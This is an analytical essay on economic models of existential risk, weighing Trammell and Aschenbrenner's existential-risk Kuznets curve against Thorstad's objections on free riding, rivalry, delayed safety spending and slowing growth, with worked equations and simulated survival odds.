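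If all risk were transition risk, the safest course would be to stop developing technology. In Jones's model, a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops. That would also end the time of perils, but unlike in Aschenbrenner's account, people would be safe because they had stopped inventing dangerous things, and their safety would depend largely on everyone keeping to that decision.

The dangers Thorstad lists probably include both state risks and transition risks. Once methods for making a pathogen are widely available, bioterrorism looks mostly like a state risk. Losing control of a new AI system looks more like a transition risk, and Jones models AI that way. The revised model supports a much firmer conclusion about pathogens than about AI.

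### What changed in 2025

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have become more careful about the benefits of speed. In one abstract of their 2024 working paper, they conclude that acceleration typically decreases the risk of a catastrophe ever occurring. In the December 2024 abstract, they limit this to "sector-neutral" acceleration and make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk.

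In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead ask which growth rate would minimize cumulative risk. They find that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". They argue that below it, faster technological development both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. The paper still includes the existential risk Kuznets curve as one of two ways development can make the world safer. The other is that technological solutions arrive sooner.

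A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, explains why the safest growth rate might have an upper limit. If running twice as many experiments at once more than doubles the hazard, faster growth increases transition risk, and at some point the added risk outweighs the benefit of leaving dangerous states sooner. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is above zero.

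This conclusion is more guarded than the one from 2024 and leaves more room for Thorstad's view of technology as a source of danger. It also addresses a different question from his. A positive growth rate could be safer than stagnation even if the perils lasted for thousands of years, but the pessimist's argument requires them to end within a few centuries.

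## Would societies spend enough on safety, and soon enough?

Both versions of the model assume a single planner who weighs the whole world's interests and can make everyone comply. Thorstad's second doubt, in *High risk, low reward*, is that real societies have no such planner. Safety is a global public good, because it protects countries whether or not they pay for it. Even the largest country bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, and each country would prefer to leave the work to others. Much of the loss also falls in the distant future, which people neglect because of impatience, cognitive biases and short election cycles.

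Thorstad adds that pessimists themselves think the world has radically underfunded work on existential risk. A pessimist who relies on Aschenbrenner's curve therefore has to explain why societies that she thinks are far from optimal spending now would get close to it later.

When Aschenbrenner posted his draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether free riding and impatience might leave society far from spending the right amount on safety. If so, more spending on safety might do much more good than faster growth. Aschenbrenner answered that this "could definitely be the case". Trammell, who had supervised the work, suggested comparing the planner's choice with what countries would choose separately, but the 2024 paper doesn't make that comparison.

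### What impatience covers

Aschenbrenner describes the planner in his draft as impatient and selfish, since it discounts the future at 2% a year and gives no extra weight to a growing population. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as welfare today, and welfare five centuries from now counts for almost nothing. Thorstad grants that the model allows for impatience, but says it leaves out the other obstacles.

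The model's discount rate partly accounts for short election cycles, because a government that looks only a few years ahead behaves much like a planner with a very high discount rate. In the revised model, a higher discount rate raises the hazard but does not change how fast it eventually falls. A planner who discounted at 20% a year instead of 2% would value the future about a tenth as much and, in the long run, would tolerate a hazard about six times as high at each level of technology. A society that consistently underestimated the danger would make a similar mistake.

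Free riding is a separate problem that patience doesn't solve. A country could value its own citizens' futures exactly as the planner does and still spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

### Free riding and rivalry

The revised paper doesn't calculate how much free riding would matter, but its equations are easy to adapt. Once the planner starts making sacrifices, it sets policy so that β·δ·v = C^(1−γ), which balances the danger of a little more consumption against the benefit. If the world consists of 20 equal countries, each taking the others' policies as given, a sacrifice by one country lowers the world's hazard by only a twentieth as much as the same sacrifice by all 20. Each country therefore acts as if β were a twentieth of its true value.

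With the paper's illustrative values, these countries would wait about 135 years before making any sacrifices for safety, whereas the planner would start after about 25. The hazard would peak at around 1.6% a year, roughly nine times the planner's peak, and then decline, in the long run as fast as under the planner. Even so, free riding would reduce humanity's chance of long-run survival to about 2%, compared with 65% under the planner.

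This also suggests that Thorstad is too quick to dismiss unity because it gives at most twenty times as much reason to act. In this example, unity lowers the long-run hazard by a factor of only about eleven, but together with growing wealth, that is enough to turn near-certain catastrophe into a good chance of survival.

Treating the world as twenty equal countries is a crude simplification. Real countries differ in size and sometimes keep treaties, both of which help, but competition between them can make the outcome much worse than free riding alone would.

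Carl Shulman made this last point in an online comment on Aschenbrenner's draft. He thought treating policy as one collective choice between consumption and danger assumed away nearly the whole problem. A world that chose collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, since it would gain nothing from bombing itself, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19. Real states build dangerous technology partly because they fear conquest or falling behind, and Shulman argued that this fear can drive them to build it however much they consume.

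The planner's condition shows why rivalry is a serious objection. The hazard falls towards zero because the benefit of extra consumption, C^(1−γ), shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Suppose cutting corners on safety also gives a country an advantage over its rivals, worth a constant amount, a, however rich the country is. The condition then becomes β·δ·v = C^(1−γ) + a, and the hazard can never fall below a/(βv). Because this minimum is above zero, catastrophe eventually occurs.

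More concern for the future might not help here, because states that care about the next thousand years may fight harder to control them. But rich countries have more to lose from a war, and a good agreement between rivals would benefit people alive today. Neither version of the model addresses whether states' fear of falling behind their rivals shrinks with wealth, as the desire for consumption does.

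### What the revised paper says about policy failure

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may not be optimal. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on special concern for the far future, and that governments respond far too weakly even at a conventional discount rate.

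With the values that the paper's simulation uses for the present, a planner who discounts at 2% a year would consider the $400 billion programme in Shulman and Thornley's estimate worth nearly twenty times its cost. If that estimate is even roughly right, the world is failing to buy safety that a fairly selfish planner would buy at once.

The trend in safety spending is more encouraging than its level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner hold that the share of potential consumption people give up for existential safety has only ever increased. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, but they think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the work on smaller disasters. However, we would expect spending to rise from almost nothing whether societies end up spending enough or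 only a tenth of what is needed.

In the paper's conclusion, policy failure appears mainly as a limit on the benefits of faster growth. The paper gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and take no account of how fast technology advances:

δ = A/(1 + t)²

If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because safety policy doesn't respond to the faster growth.

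Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore claim that growth has the extra benefit of speeding up safety efforts only to the extent that policy balances consumption against safety, or eventually will. They call for more research on why policy falls short.

A milder failure can ruin the case for a time of perils without overturning their conclusion about growth. Suppose society does nothing when the planner would start acting, about 25 years from now, and adopts the planner's policy after a delay. The simulation's values then give the following results.

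| Delay | Hazard per year when society acts | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 65% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | about 60% |
| 100 years | 1.3% | just over 40% |
| 150 years | 3.6% | about 15% |
| 200 years | 10% | about 1% |

Societies can apparently start spending on safety a few decades late without losing much. They would lose much more by starting two centuries late, because the hazard doubles every 35 years until someone acts to reduce it.

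The required sacrifice also grows quickly, reaching nearly half of what society could consume fifty years after the planner starts and about 70% after a century. People still get richer throughout, so they would be giving up further gains rather than lowering their standard of living. That probably makes the sacrifice easier to accept, but it is far larger than any country has made for safety in peacetime.

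### A decline that takes more than a thousand years

Even if societies followed the planner's policy, the danger would take centuries to pass. In the revised simulation, the hazard peaks at a little under 0.2% a year. It then declines by about 0.5% of its value each year, slowing to 0.4% in the long run. At that pace, the hazard reaches 0.1% per century about 1,250 years from now, and 0.01% per century nearly 600 years after that.

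This is less damaging than it looks to the pessimist's case, which needs a short perilous period, because most of the simulated risk comes early and later centuries add little. Thorstad's formula keeps risk at 20% in every perilous century and then drops it all at once. On the simulated curve, risk falls gradually, from about 14% this century to roughly 9%, 6%, 4% and 3% in the next four and about 0.3% by the tenth.

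Survival depends on the total risk along the way. In the simulation, cumulative risk from today onwards is about 0.43, roughly what humanity would face over two centuries at 20% risk per century. Although the decline takes over a thousand years, for Thorstad's purposes it is about as dangerous as a perilous period of N = 2. By contrast, twenty centuries at 20% would leave humanity about a 1% chance of survival.

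Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of long-run survival by about one percentage point. If only natural risk remains after the decline, at Ord's figure of 0.01% per century, survivors could expect about 10,000 centuries, so the cut would be worth about 100 centuries. In Thorstad's table, the value is 160 centuries if two perilous centuries are followed by the same low risk, and 82 if there are five. He says an action worth 160 centuries may well have astronomical value once the value of each century grows, and 100 is not very different.

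The curve from the 2020 model does less well, with a 19.3% chance of survival. That equals the chance of surviving a little over seven centuries at 20% risk per century. The same cut in risk would be worth only about 20 centuries.

On this model, the future could still be valuable even if existential risk is already high, provided that someone responds to the danger. If today's hazard were equivalent to 20% per century and the rest of the revised curve rose in proportion, the chance of survival would be about 40%. A planner facing that much danger would start making sacrifices within about five years, which would raise the chance to nearly 60%.

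Thorstad's demand for a short perilous period is too strong if he means that risk must reach its final low level within a few centuries. Risk only needs to start falling soon and keep falling. The simulated curve meets this weaker demand partly because its early peak is built into the model, and the delays in the table above show how much the result depends on this.

### Whether growth continues

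The decline also requires technology to keep improving for a very long time. If growth in the revised simulation stopped 500 years from now, the hazard would stay at about 2% per century. Survivors could then expect fewer than fifty more centuries, and Thorstad's second condition, a very low post-peril risk, would not be met.

The revised model assumes that technology grows at 2% a year for ever. By the time risk reached 0.1% per century, technology would let people consume some 80 billion times as much as they could today. They would consume only about one part in three million of that, but would still be tens of thousands of times richer than people are now. Thorstad argues in an appendix to *High risk, low reward* that endless exponential growth is implausible. Growth of 2.1% a year would take today's average income of $12,000 past $10^100 within 110 centuries, and he says no economist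 projects that. His objection is about the value of future centuries, but it applies equally to the growth that is supposed to make them safe.

Slower growth can be enough, within limits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology that grows as a power of time, t^k, so that its percentage growth rate, k/t, keeps shrinking. Survival is then possible only if:

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

(The paper prints α − β in the denominator, which would make the threshold negative.) At the illustrative values, k must be more than 5. With k = 5, growth that is 2% a year now falls to 1% after 250 years and to 0.5% after 750. If growth slows faster than that, the hazard still shrinks, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

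The 2020 model gives some idea of what k might be, because it ties growth to the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner writes that safety technology would stop improving without population growth, but his equations give a slightly better result, in which a fixed number of researchers would still make discoveries and technology would grow as a power of time.

But the power is probably too low. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas, Aschenbrenner's range for αλ/(1 − φ) implies that potential consumption would grow as t^k with k between 1/2 and 2. If doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, the same range allows a higher k, but k would reach 5 only if αλ/(1 − φ) were near the top of its range and the returns to adding researchers diminished very strongly.

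The population may even shrink. Thorstad cites demographic models that project this, again as a reason to doubt that future centuries will be much more valuable than this one. He doesn't connect the projections with Aschenbrenner's curve, but they may be a bigger problem for it than his remark about consumption. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, discoveries dwindle and technology approaches an upper limit, which in the revised model makes catastrophe certain.

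The 2020 model offers an odd way to avoid this. Risk in that model depends on the total size of the economy, so the hazard can fall to zero if the population shrinks forever and ε is greater than β. But this would leave fewer and fewer people to protect, which is not the future pessimists hope to save.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the dependence on population by assuming steady growth, but they don't explain what would keep technology improving if the number of researchers fell.
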